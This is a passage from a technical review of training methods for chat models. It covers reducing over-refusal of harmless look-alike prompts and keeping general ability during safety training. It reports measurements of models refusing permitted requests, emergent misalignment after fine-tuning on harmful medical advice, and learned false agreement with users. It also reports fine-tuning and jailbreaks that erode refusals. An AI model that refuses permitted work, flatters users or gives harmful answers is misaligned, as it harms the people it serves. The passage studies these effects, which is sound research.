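The XSTest results are weak evidence about new prompts, because training and testing used the same 250 prompts. On the other four sets, DCR raised the share of answered prompts by 3 to 37 points over ordinary training. Safety improved by nine points on the smallest model and fell by one or two on the others. The OR-Bench result for the smallest model is uncertain, because the paper gives it as 83 per cent in its main results and 93 per cent in two later tables.

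General ability fell slightly. MMLU scores dropped by one or two points, and Llama lost five or six points on two multiple-choice science tests. A language-model judge preferred the DCR model's answers to the ordinarily trained model's 52 per cent of the time for the smallest model, but only 46 per cent for the two larger ones.

Adding the look-alikes to the SFT data had surprisingly little effect, even on the prompts the model had trained on. The look-alikes made up only about 1 per cent of that data, whereas DCR drew look-alikes and harmful prompts in balanced numbers. The difference between SFT and DCR may therefore be due more to the amount of look-alike data than to the contrastive loss.

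Chen and colleagues' retest supports this reading. They trained three chat models on 500 examples, of which 100 were look-alikes with helpful answers. With that larger share, adding DCR beat plain SFT in only 7 of 15 comparisons on look-alikes. DCR also scored lower than plain SFT on both safety tests and on MMLU for every model. Chen and colleagues were testing a competitor to their own method, and they used models that had already been through safety training, whereas DCR was designed for pretrained models. Still, the retest gives little reason to prefer DCR when a developer can add more look-alikes with helpful answers.

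Their own method, GOAL, also uses Circle loss but changes the gradients too. It finds the ten main directions of the harmful prompts' gradients, then removes the part of each look-alike's gradient g that lies along them, leaving g − Pg, where P projects onto those directions. Training on the helpful answer then no longer moves the model along the directions associated with refusal. The harmful gradients stay as they were, so the method does not remove their spread. Still, GOAL answered more harmless prompts than plain SFT in all 15 comparisons, by 2 to 14 points, and scored at least as well on both safety tests. Some of the training examples came from three of the five look-alike benchmarks, but GOAL also improved results on the other two.

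### Pairs that reject the refusal

A contrastive pair can train a model not to refuse harmless requests. For a question about how to stop a Python process, the chosen response explains how, and the rejected response refuses. This reverses the usual safety pair, in which the refusal is chosen, so its effect on harmful prompts matters as much as its effect on harmless ones.

Consider a harmful prompt and a harmless prompt that resembles it. For each, define the refusal margin as the log-probability of refusing minus that of complying. Let the gradients of the two margins have unit length and a cosine similarity of ρ. The table shows how much each update with equal coefficients changes the margins per unit of step size.

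| Training pair | Harmful prompt, ρ = 0.8 | Look-alike, ρ = 0.8 | Harmful prompt, ρ = 0.2 | Look-alike, ρ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompt, refusal chosen | +1.0 | +0.8 | +1.0 | +0.2 |
| Look-alike, helpful answer chosen | −0.8 | −1.0 | −0.2 | −1.0 |
| Both, with equal weights | +0.2 | −0.2 | +0.8 | −0.8 |

Either pair alone moves both margins in the same direction. Together they can separate the prompts, but a high similarity narrows the range of weights that works. With ρ = 0.8, the look-alike pairs must have between 0.8 and 1.25 times the weight of the harmful ones. Below that range, refusals of the look-alike increase, and above it, refusals of the harmful prompt decrease. With ρ = 0.2, any ratio between 0.2 and 5 works. DCR is meant to achieve this wider range. The effect of similarity may also explain why the right share of harmless data differed so much between models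 in the Arabic study.

Wu and colleagues used GPT-4o to rewrite prompts to include suspicious contexts, alarming words or extreme emotions. They checked that the results were still harmless and searched for versions that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct would confidently refuse. For 3,000 such prompts, GPT-4o then wrote a helpful answer as the chosen response and a refusal as the rejected one. The researchers combined these examples with the safety data set TRIDENT-Core and trained the same Llama model with SFT or DPO.

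The table gives the percentage of prompts refused, as classified by a GPT model. HarmBench and JailbreakV contain harmful prompts, and many in JailbreakV disguise the request. SGTest contains harmless prompts based on Singaporean culture, and EvoRefuse-Test contains 582 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, found by the same search.

| Training | HarmBench | JailbreakV | XSTest, harmless | SGTest | EvoRefuse-Test |
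|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 60 | 10 | 15 | 66 |
| SFT on the safety data alone | 100 | 81 | 55 | 54 | 98 |
| SFT with the look-alikes | 96 | 74 | 7 | 9 | 25 |
| DPO with the look-alikes | 95 | 67 | 5 | 6 | 23 |

SFT on the helpful answers accounts for nearly all of the improvement. Compared with SFT, DPO lowered the refusal rate by two or three more points on harmless prompts, a difference that could be due to chance on XSTest, and by seven points on harmful JailbreakV prompts. These figures fit a general shift away from refusing, like the one in the table above when look-alike pairs have too much weight. They do not show that the rejected refusals made the model better at telling harmless prompts from harmful ones.

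A second measure, which looks for standard refusal openings, makes the DPO model seem better on harmless prompts than the judge does. It gives refusal rates of 2 per cent on XSTest and 1 per cent on SGTest, compared with the judge's 5 and 6 per cent. On HarmBench, it gives 89 per cent, compared with the judge's 95. For the SFT model, the two measures agree within one percentage point on all three sets. DPO had lowered the probability of the stock phrases in the rejected responses, so the model probably still declined some requests using different wording. Developers who train against refusals therefore need a judge that evaluates the whole answer.

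Human annotators considered about 5 per cent of the EvoRefuse-Test prompts debatable and 2 per cent unsafe, so zero refusals isn't the right goal on such tests.

### Refusing because the model cannot know

A model should also decline some questions for reasons unrelated to harm, such as when the image it is shown doesn't contain the answer. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (Suresh, Dayal and colleagues, 2026) compared four training methods on this task, using 10,000 training examples. It tested three vision-language models on 900 unanswerable questions about 176 images. The questions rested on false premises, for example, or asked for information outside the frame. The table gives the percentage of questions that each model refused without any added instruction.

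| Model | Before training | SFT | DPO | ORPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-2B | 13.9 | 87.7 | 40.4 | 83.9 | 20.0 |
| InternVL3-8B | 26.6 | 90.3 | 31.1 | 87.3 | 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 34.7 | 94.9 | 88.7 | 94.2 | 38.9 |

SFT and ORPO directly raise the probability of the chosen refusal, and both had large effects on every model. DPO and SimPO depend only on relative scores and changed the InternVL models much less, as expected from the argument about relative and absolute goals. DPO's strong effect on Qwen fits that argument less well. Models trained with ORPO never refused more often than those trained with SFT, so ORPO's contrast term had no visible added effect here.

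Higher refusal rates sometimes included responses that both declined the request and tried to answer it. The smaller InternVL model gave such mixed responses up to 31 per cent of the time after SFT and 33 per cent after ORPO, and Qwen did so up to 24 per cent of the time after DPO. The main label counted each response only once, as an answer or a refusal.

None of the trained models refused any of 176 requests to describe an image, and their accuracy on MMMU, a university-level test with images, showed no detectable change. The models therefore do not refuse everything. But requests to describe an image are easy to distinguish from unanswerable questions. Over-refusal would be most likely on answerable questions that closely resemble unanswerable ones, and the test included none of these.

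Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, tested whether training a model to refuse for one reason also makes it refuse for another. They used SFT to train three chat models to decline questions beyond their knowledge and to refuse unsafe requests. The safety data also taught the models to answer harmless requests that resemble unsafe ones. Each cell below gives the percentage of harmless XSTest prompts refused, then accuracy on GSM8K.

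| Training | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4 / 65.5 | 35.3 / 62.6 | 82.8 / 47.6 |
| Knowledge only | 59.6 / 42.3 | 54.8 / 37.5 | 68.6 / 45.2 |
| Safety only | 12.4 / 50.3 | 20.4 / 71.1 | 79.6 / 50.9 |
| Knowledge, then safety | 15.2 / 66.6 | 18.2 / 70.1 | 32.4 / 51.8 |
| Safety, then knowledge | 74.8 / 35.3 | 65.8 / 60.2 | 84.2 / 45.3 |
| Both mixed together | 16.0 / 52.3 | 22.4 / 61.6 | 35.8 / 46.3 |

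Training the models to admit ignorance more than doubled Llama's refusals of harmless prompts and raised Qwen's by about 20 points. Son and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the models' activations to tell unsafe requests from matched harmless ones, and it also separated unanswerable questions from answerable ones 80 to 86 per cent of the time. A classifier trained on the questions separated unsafe requests from harmless ones only 58 to 63 per cent of the time. Refusing unsafe requests and admitting ignorance therefore share part, but not all, of their internal representation, which may explain the increase in refusals.

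Training on safety last gave far fewer refusals of harmless prompts than training on knowledge last. Son and colleagues suggest that safety training can suppress answers broadly when knowledge training follows it. A simpler explanation is that the safety data included helpful answers to harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. These examples could correct the over-refusal caused by knowledge training only if they came after it or at the same time. Mixing the safety and knowledge data kept over-refusal almost as low but lowered GSM8K accuracy more.

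Some of the starting figures are hard to believe. The original Gemma model refused 83 per cent of XSTest's harmless prompts but only 78 per cent of its harmful ones. The original Llama refused every harmful XSTest prompt but only 21 per cent of AdvBench, a set of blatantly harmful requests. The large differences between training orders are therefore more reliable than the improvement over the original models. The study used no rejected responses, so it cannot show whether order matters in the same way for preference training.

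### Must fewer false refusals cost safety?

Several experiments show a trade-off between refusing harmful prompts and complying with harmless ones. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) used pairs that taught a model which instructions take priority, then tested several DPO variants on XSTest. One variant refused every harmful prompt but also refused 73.5 per cent of the harmless ones. Another complied with 55.6 per cent of the harmless prompts and refused 91.0 per cent of the harmful ones. The SFT model complied with 92.0 per cent of the harmless prompts but refused only 77.4 per cent of the harmful ones.

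A method can appear to improve or reduce safety depending on the baseline. *OPIUM* (2026) shifts a model's activations instead of training its weights. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an ordinary shift towards refusal cut successful harmful requests from 32.5 to 14.1 per cent, but it also cut full answers to harmless prompts from 56.3 to 38.4 per cent. With OPIUM's shift, 27.5 per cent of harmful requests succeeded and 61.3 per cent of harmless prompts got full answers. Both results are better than the original model's, but OPIUM gave up most of the ordinary shift's safety gain.

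Wu and colleagues' SFT results show the same pattern. Adding look-alikes to the safety data lowered refusals on JailbreakV from 81 to 74 per cent and refusals of harmless XSTest prompts from 55 to 7 per cent. The original model refused 60 per cent on JailbreakV and 10 per cent on the harmless XSTest prompts, so the combined training still made it safer and less prone to over-refusal. GOAL improved on SFT with look-alikes without lowering either safety score. These results show that reducing false refusals doesn't always make a model less safe. DOOR's XSTest figures don't help settle this because they appear to mix harmful and harmless prompts.

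The evidence is weaker for disguised attacks. Most of the safety scores here come from plainly harmful requests, which a trained model refuses by a wide margin, so its tendency to refuse could weaken considerably before these scores fell. Adding the look-alikes lowered the HarmBench score of Wu and colleagues' SFT model by four points, and switching to DPO lowered it by one more. On JailbreakV, each change lowered the score by seven points. A developer who adds helpful answers or pairs to reduce over-refusal should therefore repeat the tests with disguised requests, where a loss of safety is likely to appear first.

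## Keeping instruction-following and general ability

Refusal tests do not show whether a model has become worse at the requests it still answers. To check this, developers need to test at least four abilities: instruction-following (meeting a request's stated requirements, such as a word limit), knowledge (recalling facts), reasoning (working through several steps to a correct result), and tool use (calling an outside program, such as a calendar, in the exact format it accepts).

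These abilities can change separately. In *C-Δθ Circuit Restricted Weight Arithmetic for Selective Refusal*, Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) edited two chat models to refuse one category of harmful request at a time, using a method explained below. Each cell lists the IFEval, MMLU and GSM8K scores, in that order.

| Category the model learned to refuse | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Gemma-3-4B-IT |
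|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 73.9 / 63.1 / 84.4 | 74.3 / 53.2 / 78.2 |
| Crime | 73.0 / 64.1 / 83.2 | 74.5 / 54.7 / 76.7 |
| Hate | 74.3 / 63.2 / 84.3 | 73.4 / 53.2 / 77.1 |
| Health advice | 68.9 / 62.3 / 83.6 | 73.6 / 52.6 / 76.6 |
| Legal advice | 68.9 / 63.5 / 84.0 | 75.2 / 54.2 / 77.0 |
| Sexual content | 65.4 / 62.3 / 83.8 | 74.9 / 53.5 / 75.7 |

After the edit for sexual content, Llama lost 8.5 points on IFEval but less than one point on MMLU and GSM8K. A developer who tested only knowledge and arithmetic would have missed the drop. Some of it may come from refusals, which fail most of IFEval's checks. The three Llama versions with the largest drops also refused 6 to 11 per cent of harmless prompts, while the other two refused at most 2.6 per cent. But Gemma's health and legal versions refused harmless prompts about as often as those three Llama versions and kept their IFEval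 scores. Each score comes from a single training run, and with 541 prompts, chance could move an IFEval score by almost four points.

Many studies of refusal training don't test on IFEval. Zhao and colleagues tested DOOR's effect on general ability only with HellaSwag, and Bilibili developers reported forgetting after training on human-written refusals but gave no scores.

### Four ways to limit side effects

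| Device | What it does | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Retain data | Adds the SFT gradient of answers worth keeping, with coefficient c | Suitable prompts and answers |
| KL penalty | Pulls the model's next-token distributions on retain data back towards the starting model's | Retain data and a frozen copy of the model |
| Gradient projection | Removes the part of the new task's gradient that would increase the loss on retain data | Retain data and a second gradient at every step |
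| Model difference | Subtracts one fine-tuned model's weights from another's and adds the scaled result to the original | Two training runs, and tests to choose the scale |

Retain data and the KL penalty can use the same examples, but they push on the logits differently. At a position where the retain answer continues with token k, the two updates are

$$\text{SFT: } e_k - p_\theta, \qquad\qquad \text{KL penalty: } p_{\text{ref}} - p_\theta$$

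where p<sub>θ</sub> and p<sub>ref</sub> are the next-token probabilities of the current and the starting model. (This penalty is D<sub>KL</sub>(π<sub>ref</sub> ‖ π<sub>θ</sub>), with the models in the opposite order from RLHF's.)

Suppose the starting model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the retain answer uses the second. At the start of training, SFT changes the logits by −0.6, +0.7 and −0.1, while the KL penalty doesn't change them. If refusal training then shifts the probabilities to 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, the penalty changes the logits by +0.2, −0.1 and −0.1, which moves the probabilities back towards their starting values. SFT still raises the second token's logit, even though that token is already more likely than it was in the starting model.

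The difference disappears on average if the starting model wrote the retain answers. The second token would then appear 30 per cent of the time, and the average of e<sub>k</sub> would equal p<sub>ref</sub>. A KL penalty therefore acts like SFT on an unlimited supply of the model's own continuations. Retain answers from people or other models also teach the model a new way of writing.

### Trading a new skill against old behaviour

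Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues compared seven retention methods in *Selective Generalization*. In their main experiment, they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice. Such training usually makes a model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects too, an effect known as emergent misalignment. The goal was for the model to learn the bad medical advice but behave well everywhere else, as an artificial stand-in for any behaviour that is useful in one setting and dangerous if it spreads. The retain data was about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers.

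The researchers plotted how well each model had learned the medical task against how often it gave acceptable answers to general questions. Most methods have an adjustable strength. Increasing it protects general behaviour but weakens the new skill, so each of these methods traces a curve on the plot. A method is better if its curve lies further out, because it keeps more of the old behaviour for the same amount of new skill.

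Every method showed this trade-off, and a KL penalty and DPO worked best. Simply mixing in the retain data slightly reduced good behaviour on general questions. Giving that data more weight helped, but worsened performance on the medical task. Azarbal and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, in which the model learns the retain examples without keeping the broader behaviour they represent.

The logit updates suggest that the gap between the KL penalty and mixing may also depend on who wrote the retain answers. A reader who commented on the post was surprised by the gap, because the two methods should be similar when the starting model wrote those answers. If another source wrote them, SFT would pull the model towards that source's answers as well as away from misalignment. Repeating the experiment with answers sampled from Qwen itself would test this explanation.

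DPO's success shows that a contrastive gradient can preserve behaviour as well as change it. Each retain prompt came with an aligned answer and a misaligned one, and the researchers kept the total number of samples equal across methods. The misaligned answers directly signal what to avoid. DPO's weight on a pair also rises if the medical training makes the misaligned answer more likely relative to the aligned one. The experiment does not measure the effects of these two advantages separately.

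In a second experiment, a different method, gradient projection, gave the best balance. The researchers trained Gemma-2b-it on greatest common divisor problems in which users sometimes proposed an answer and asked for confirmation. The proposed answers were always correct, so the model learned to agree, and it then confirmed false claims about other mathematics, capital cities and medicine. The retain data consisted of corrections to false claims about capitals. The KL penalty and a penalty on changes to internal activations also looked promising, but the results varied widely over six runs per method, so this ranking is much less certain than the medical one.

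Retain data mainly protects behaviour that resembles it. In the mathematics experiment, only corrections about greatest common divisors prevented false agreement on that subject. A toy experiment shows the same limit more clearly. Gemma-2-2b-it learned to assign colours to points according to a trigger word from one of seven categories. Retraining it to swap the colours for words about positive emotions reduced its accuracy on every other category to zero. Adding one trigger word from another category to the retraining data usually restored accuracy only on that word. Adding five words from one category also restored accuracy on other words, but words for negative emotions, which are close in meaning to the changed category, recovered slowest.

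For refusal training, this implies that the retain data should include examples of tool calls and strict formatting, because ordinary conversations alone are not enough to protect those abilities.

### Removing the conflicting part of a gradient

Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SafeGrad*, consider a company that lets customers fine-tune its chat model on their own data, some of which may be harmful. Let g<sub>u</sub> be the gradient of the loss on the customer's data and g<sub>s</sub> the gradient of the loss on a small set of safety examples. If their inner product is negative, a step that improves the customer's task makes the safety loss worse. SafeGrad then removes the conflicting part before combining the two:

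$$g_u' = g_u - \frac{\langle g_u, g_s\rangle}{\|g_s\|^2}\,g_s, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,(g_u' + \rho\, g_s)$$

Suppose g<sub>u</sub> = (−0.5, 1), g<sub>s</sub> = (1, 0) and ρ = 1. A step using the sum of the original gradients would lower the safety loss by 0.5 per unit of step size. The projected gradient g<sub>u</sub>′ is (0, 1), which no longer affects the safety loss, so the combined step lowers it by 1.

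SafeGrad subtracts a negative multiple of g<sub>s</sub>, which has the same effect as raising ρ from 1 to 1.5 for this step. Gradient projection is therefore a weighted sum that increases the weight on safety whenever the two goals conflict. To preserve general ability during refusal training, a developer could replace the customer's loss with the refusal loss and the safety loss with an ordinary retain loss. GOAL, the method for reducing over-refusal described earlier, uses a related projection.

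SafeGrad's safety loss is a KL penalty on the safety examples. The table shows the percentage of harmful prompts that Gemma-3-4B-IT answered unsafely after it was trained to classify the sentiment of film reviews. The customer's data contained 1,000 examples, and the last two methods also used 100 safety examples.

| Training | 5% harmful data | 15% harmful data | 25% harmful data | Average task accuracy |
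|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 34.9 | 53.0 | 53.8 | 94.3 |
| SFT with safety examples mixed in | 3.1 | 24.2 | 37.5 | 94.2 |
| SafeGrad | 3.3 | 4.3 | 4.2 | 93.7 |

Mixing safety examples into the training data works when little of the data is harmful but fails as the harmful share grows, whereas SafeGrad remains effective. However, the methods differ in more than the projection. Safety examples make up only about a tenth of the mixed data, while SafeGrad computes a separate safety gradient at every step and gives it the same weight as the customer's gradient.

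The choice of safety loss also matters a lot. With only ten safety examples, SafeGrad's unsafe-answer rate on harmful prompts was 4.6 per cent with the KL penalty and 31.5 per cent with SFT on the safe answers. The main ablations don't test the KL penalty without the projection, so it is unclear how much the projection adds. The measured conflict between the two gradients was small. Their cosine was 0.02 on harmless data, −0.05 when a quarter of the data was harmful, and only −0.16 when all of it was.

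The full method used nearly four times as many gigabyte-hours (memory multiplied by computing time) as SFT, and the version with an SFT safety loss used about twice as many. Yi and colleagues report unsafe answers and accuracy on the customer's task, but not IFEval scores or any other measure of ability outside that task. Their results show that a model can keep its refusals while learning something new, but they don't show whether it keeps its other abilities.

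### Subtracting one fine-tuned model from another

Model differences turn two ordinary SFT runs into a contrastive update. Start two copies of a model at θ<sub>0</sub>. Train one copy on the chosen response and the other on the rejected response, for one step each:

$$\theta_+ = \theta_0 + \eta\, g^+, \qquad \theta_- = \theta_0 + \eta\, g^-, \qquad \theta_+ - \theta_- = \eta\,(g^+ - g^-)$$

The difference is exactly the contrastive gradient with equal coefficients. Adding α times this difference to the original model is the same as taking a contrastive step of size αη.

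A task vector is the fine-tuned weights minus the original ones. *Model Merging* (2026) states that after one epoch of gradient descent, meaning a single step on the whole data set, the task vector equals the negative gradient of the loss times the learning rate η. Over several epochs, the equality is approximate, with an error of order η². *On Task Vectors and Gradients* (2025) derives these error terms for models that combine several tasks.

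The equality fails because each copy computes its second gradient at a different point. Let H+ and H− be the matrices of second derivatives of the two log-probabilities. After two steps, ignoring terms of order η³ and higher, the difference between the models is

$$2\eta\,(g^+ - g^-) + \eta^2\left(H^+ g^+ - H^- g^-\right)$$

Two contrastive steps on a single model would instead give

$$2\eta\,(g^+ - g^-) + \eta^2\left(H^+ - H^-\right)(g^+ - g^-)$$

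This second expression contains products such as H+g−, which describe how training against the rejected response changes the gradient of the chosen one. This interaction does not occur in separate training runs.

Developers normally train on small batches, so the equality fails even within the first epoch. *Task Vector Descent* (2026) derives the correction for this case and shows that scaling a task vector differs from scaling the learning rate. Halving either one halves the gradient terms, but the corrections shrink to half with the vector and to a quarter with the learning rate.

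The earlier example with starting probabilities of 0.10, 0.20 and 0.70 shows how much the methods can differ. The table gives the total changes to the logits of the chosen response, the rejected response and everything else after steps of size 1.

| Steps | Difference between two SFT models | Equal contrast on one model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.00, −1.00, 0 | +1.00, −1.00, 0 |
| 2 | +1.78, −1.71, −0.07 | +2.00, −2.00, 0 |
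| 10 | +3.59, −3.46, −0.13 | +10.00, −10.00, 0 |

Each separate run is ordinary SFT, which slows down as its target becomes likely, so the difference between the resulting models grows ever more slowly. Training on a contrast with constant coefficients does not slow down in this way. Model differences therefore avoid the runaway negative gradient during training, but a developer can cause the same problem afterwards by choosing too large an α.

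### Limiting the difference to selected weights

Kasliwal and colleagues credit a 2025 paper by Fierro and Roger with applying this idea to behaviour, under the name contrastive weight steering. The developer fine-tunes two copies of a model towards opposite behaviours, subtracts one copy's weights from the other's and adds the difference to the weights of the model that users will receive. Kasliwal and colleagues argue that changing weights throughout the network causes unnecessary side effects. Their method, C-ΔΘ, changes less than 5 per cent of the weights.

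C-ΔΘ first looks for the parts of the network that most affect refusal. It runs the model on the same harmful prompt followed by either a refusal opening or a compliant one, and estimates how much each output channel of the MLP layers affects the next-token distribution. It keeps the top 15 or 20 per cent of channels and trains only their weights in two copies of the model, one to write refusal openings to harmful prompts and the other to write compliant openings. The researchers then multiply the difference between the two copies' weights by α and add it to the original model. They choose α for each model and category by testing a range of values, allowing refusals on at most 10 or 15 per cent of harmless prompts.

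Across six models and five categories, the edited models refused between 14 and 93 per cent of harmful prompts. They also refused 0.6 to 12.8 per cent of harmless ones, compared with at most 1.4 per cent before editing. The table averages the five categories for the two models the researchers studied most closely. Each cell gives the percentage of harmful prompts refused, then the percentage of harmless ones. The unrestricted version applies contrastive weight steering to all the MLP output weights.

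| Weights changed | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Gemma-3-4B-IT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.8 / 1.2 | 22.6 / 0.4 |
| All MLP output channels | 65.0 / 8.3 | 65.9 / 5.2 |
| The most important channels (C-ΔΘ) | 65.0 / 5.6 | 69.0 / 5.6 |
| The least important channels | 44.7 / 1.3 | 65.4 / 8.2 |

Selecting which channels to edit helped modestly. Kasliwal and colleagues emphasise the crime category on Llama, where selection cut refusals of harmless prompts from 15.4 to 2.6 per cent and barely changed the refusal rate on harmful ones. That category accounts for nearly all of Llama's average improvement. In the other four, refusals of harmless prompts averaged 6.5 per cent without selection and 6.3 per cent with it. On Gemma, editing the channels that seemed least important worked almost as well against harmful prompts but caused more refusals of harmless ones.

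The main results give IFEval, MMLU and GSM8K scores only for the original models and C-ΔΘ, not for unrestricted weight steering, so they can't show whether changing fewer weights preserves more ability.

### Subtracting a control

In *Constitutional Adapters*, Lowet and Kurzeja (2026) first contrasted refused harmful requests with successful jailbreaks. The resulting adapters and steering vectors worked poorly against attacks they had not been trained on, so the researchers switched to about 18,000 synthetic documents in which an AI under difficult conditions follows the principles in Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models. A control set of similar size teaches careful work but contains nothing about values.

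They trained a low-rank adapter on each set and subtracted the control adapter from the constitutional one. The subtraction is meant to cancel what the documents share, such as style and format, and leave the effect of the principles. The two sets are not chosen and rejected answers to the same prompts.

On Qwen3.5-4B, the difference raised the success rate of defences against multi-turn attacks by about 30 percentage points, although the training data contained no harmful requests. It was more than three times as effective against these attacks as steering the model's activations along a refusal direction, but it had considerable drawbacks. The table shows the original scores and the changes in percentage points, averaged over three runs.

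| Test | Original | Control adapter | Constitutional adapter alone | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals of harmless XSTest prompts | 5.0 | +3.8 | +17.0 | +19.3 |
| Refusals on the harder OR-Bench subset | 76.4 | −17.6 | +3.7 | +8.1 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 73.8 | −2.9 | −6.1 | −4.2 |
| GSM8K (arithmetic reasoning) | 96.2 | 0.0 | −2.4 | −2.2 |
| BigCodeBench (programming) | 45.8 | −6.6 | −24.4 | −20.8 |
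| BFCL (tool calls) | 78.3 | −9.8 | −17.5 | −14.3 |

The model lost almost half of its programming score and nearly a fifth of its tool-use score. Lowet and Kurzeja describe knowledge and mathematics as largely preserved, which fits the GSM8K results, but MMLU fell by at least four points in all three runs, each with an uncertainty of 2.4 points. Subtracting the control recovered only a small part of the losses, so most of the damage to programming did not come from features that the two sets of documents shared.

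The effect on over-refusal was also hard to predict. Refusals of harmless XSTest prompts rose by 7, 16 and 35 points in runs that differed only in random seed. Reducing α lessens this side effect but also weakens the defence. A version that acts on activations instead of weights lost only 8 points in programming, but its tool-use score fell about as much. Refusal steering lowered scores by at most two points on each of the four ability tests, but it protected much less well against multi-turn attacks. The ability tests do not include IFEval, but the drop in tool-use scores suggests that the models had become worse at following an exact format.

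The control adapter made jailbreaks more successful even though its training documents were harmless. Gradient projection might not prevent this kind of gradual damage, because it acts only when it detects a conflict between gradients, and Yi and colleagues found almost no conflict on harmless data. The two studies used different models and data, so this still needs to be tested.

### Pairs that teach instruction-following

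Developers can also use contrastive pairs to improve instruction-following directly, by choosing a response that meets every constraint and rejecting one that breaks some of them. *From Complex to Simple* (He, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) built such pairs from 1,467 instructions, most with three to five constraints. Llama 2 13B Chat answered each instruction, a program identified the constraints the answer broke, and GPT-3.5 Turbo corrected them one at a time. The final version became the chosen response, and each earlier version became a rejected one.

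The researchers used DPO with an anchor and mixed in 10,000 ordinary conversations as retain data. The table gives the percentage of IFEval prompts for which the model followed every instruction.

| Training | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original chat model) | 28.8 | 29.9 | 51.0 |
| SFT on answers written by GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34.0 | 41.2 | 52.1 |
| SFT on the corrected answers | 38.8 | 46.2 | 53.8 |
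| DPO with an anchor on the pairs | 42.9 | 48.2 | 54.0 |

Most of the improvement came from the corrected answers. Adding the rejected answers raised the models' scores by a further 4.1, 2.0 and 0.2 points, each within the test's uncertainty for that model. The training instructions also used the same types of constraint as IFEval, so the scores partly reflect practice on those types. On CELLO, a Chinese benchmark with mostly different constraints, Llama 2 13B rose from 40.2 to 56.1 after SFT on the corrected answers but only to 44.2 after contrastive training.

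He and colleagues conclude that the 13-billion-parameter model kept its general ability, since its average over four tests stayed at 59.9. But that average combines a four-point gain on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, with losses of one or two points on HellaSwag, MMLU and a set of science questions. SFT on the corrected answers caused slightly larger losses on those three tests. The main results include no run without the 10,000 retain conversations, so they don't show how much that data helped.

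Only 35 per cent of the corrected answers met every constraint. The chosen responses were often just less wrong than the rejected ones, as in the delta-learning experiments. Keeping only the fully correct examples reduced the data by two-thirds and gave about the same IFEval score.

*MuSC* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) makes the pairs without a stronger model. It splits an instruction into separate constraints, removes some at random and has the model answer both the full and the shortened instruction. Suppose a user asks for a warning to his grandmother that is under 50 words and avoids the word "bank". If the shortened instruction omits the ban, the model will probably use the word. That answer becomes the rejected response to the full instruction, and the answer to the full instruction becomes the chosen one.

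Both answers come from the same model, which should limit differences in style. However, they may not differ in whether they follow the constraint. The model may avoid "bank" without being told to, or use it despite the ban, and the method does not check for either case.

MuSC also gives each token its own weight in DPO's loss. It measures the entropy of the next-token distribution, which is high when the model is unsure, under both the full and the shortened instruction. A rejected token's weight is the entropy under the shortened instruction divided by the entropy under the full one, capped at 2, so the token counts for more where the missing constraint would have narrowed the choice of words. For chosen tokens, the ratio is inverted.

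The table shows results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct after training on 2,000 existing instructions. In the self-judged version, the model scored several of its own answers to make the pairs. CFBench, FollowBench and ComplexBench test how well a model follows instructions with several constraints. The first two columns give the percentage of instructions for which the model met every constraint.

| Training | CFBench | FollowBench | ComplexBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
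|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 62.4 | 61.5 | 21.1 |
| SFT | 20 | 50.1 | 53.9 | 10.0 |
| DPO on self-judged pairs | 27 | 60.9 | 62.0 | 19.9 |
| MuSC | 30 | 66.9 | 64.7 | 23.7 |

The self-judged pairs are the most useful comparison, because they come from the same model and are also used to train it with DPO. They brought little overall improvement, probably because the model is a poor judge of its own answers to complicated instructions. The poor result for SFT is weaker evidence about the value of rejected responses. The model's answers were more than a third shorter after SFT, so the training answers probably had a different style.

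MuSC did little harm to general ability. MMLU stayed at about 68 per cent, GSM8K fell from 79.1 to 77.4, and HumanEval, a programming test with only 164 problems, rose from 59.2 to 62.8, or six more correct solutions. The programming score of Qwen2-7B-Instruct fell, by two to four points, only when training omitted the token weights.

The gains were larger on models that had been through SFT but no preference training. MuSC raised one such model's FollowBench score from 33.6 to 48.9 per cent. Zephyr's developers found that DPO also needs to start from a model trained with SFT. MuSC helped Qwen2.5 models from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters too, with smaller gains for the largest.

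GPT-4o judged the responses on all four instruction-following benchmarks in the table. The main tests do not include IFEval, which checks requirements such as word limits with a program rather than a judge's opinion. Huang and colleagues warn that their training could also make a model forget its safety training, and they recommend adding safety examples. They found nothing toxic in 200 samples of the training data, but their main tests did not measure whether the trained models still refused harmful requests.
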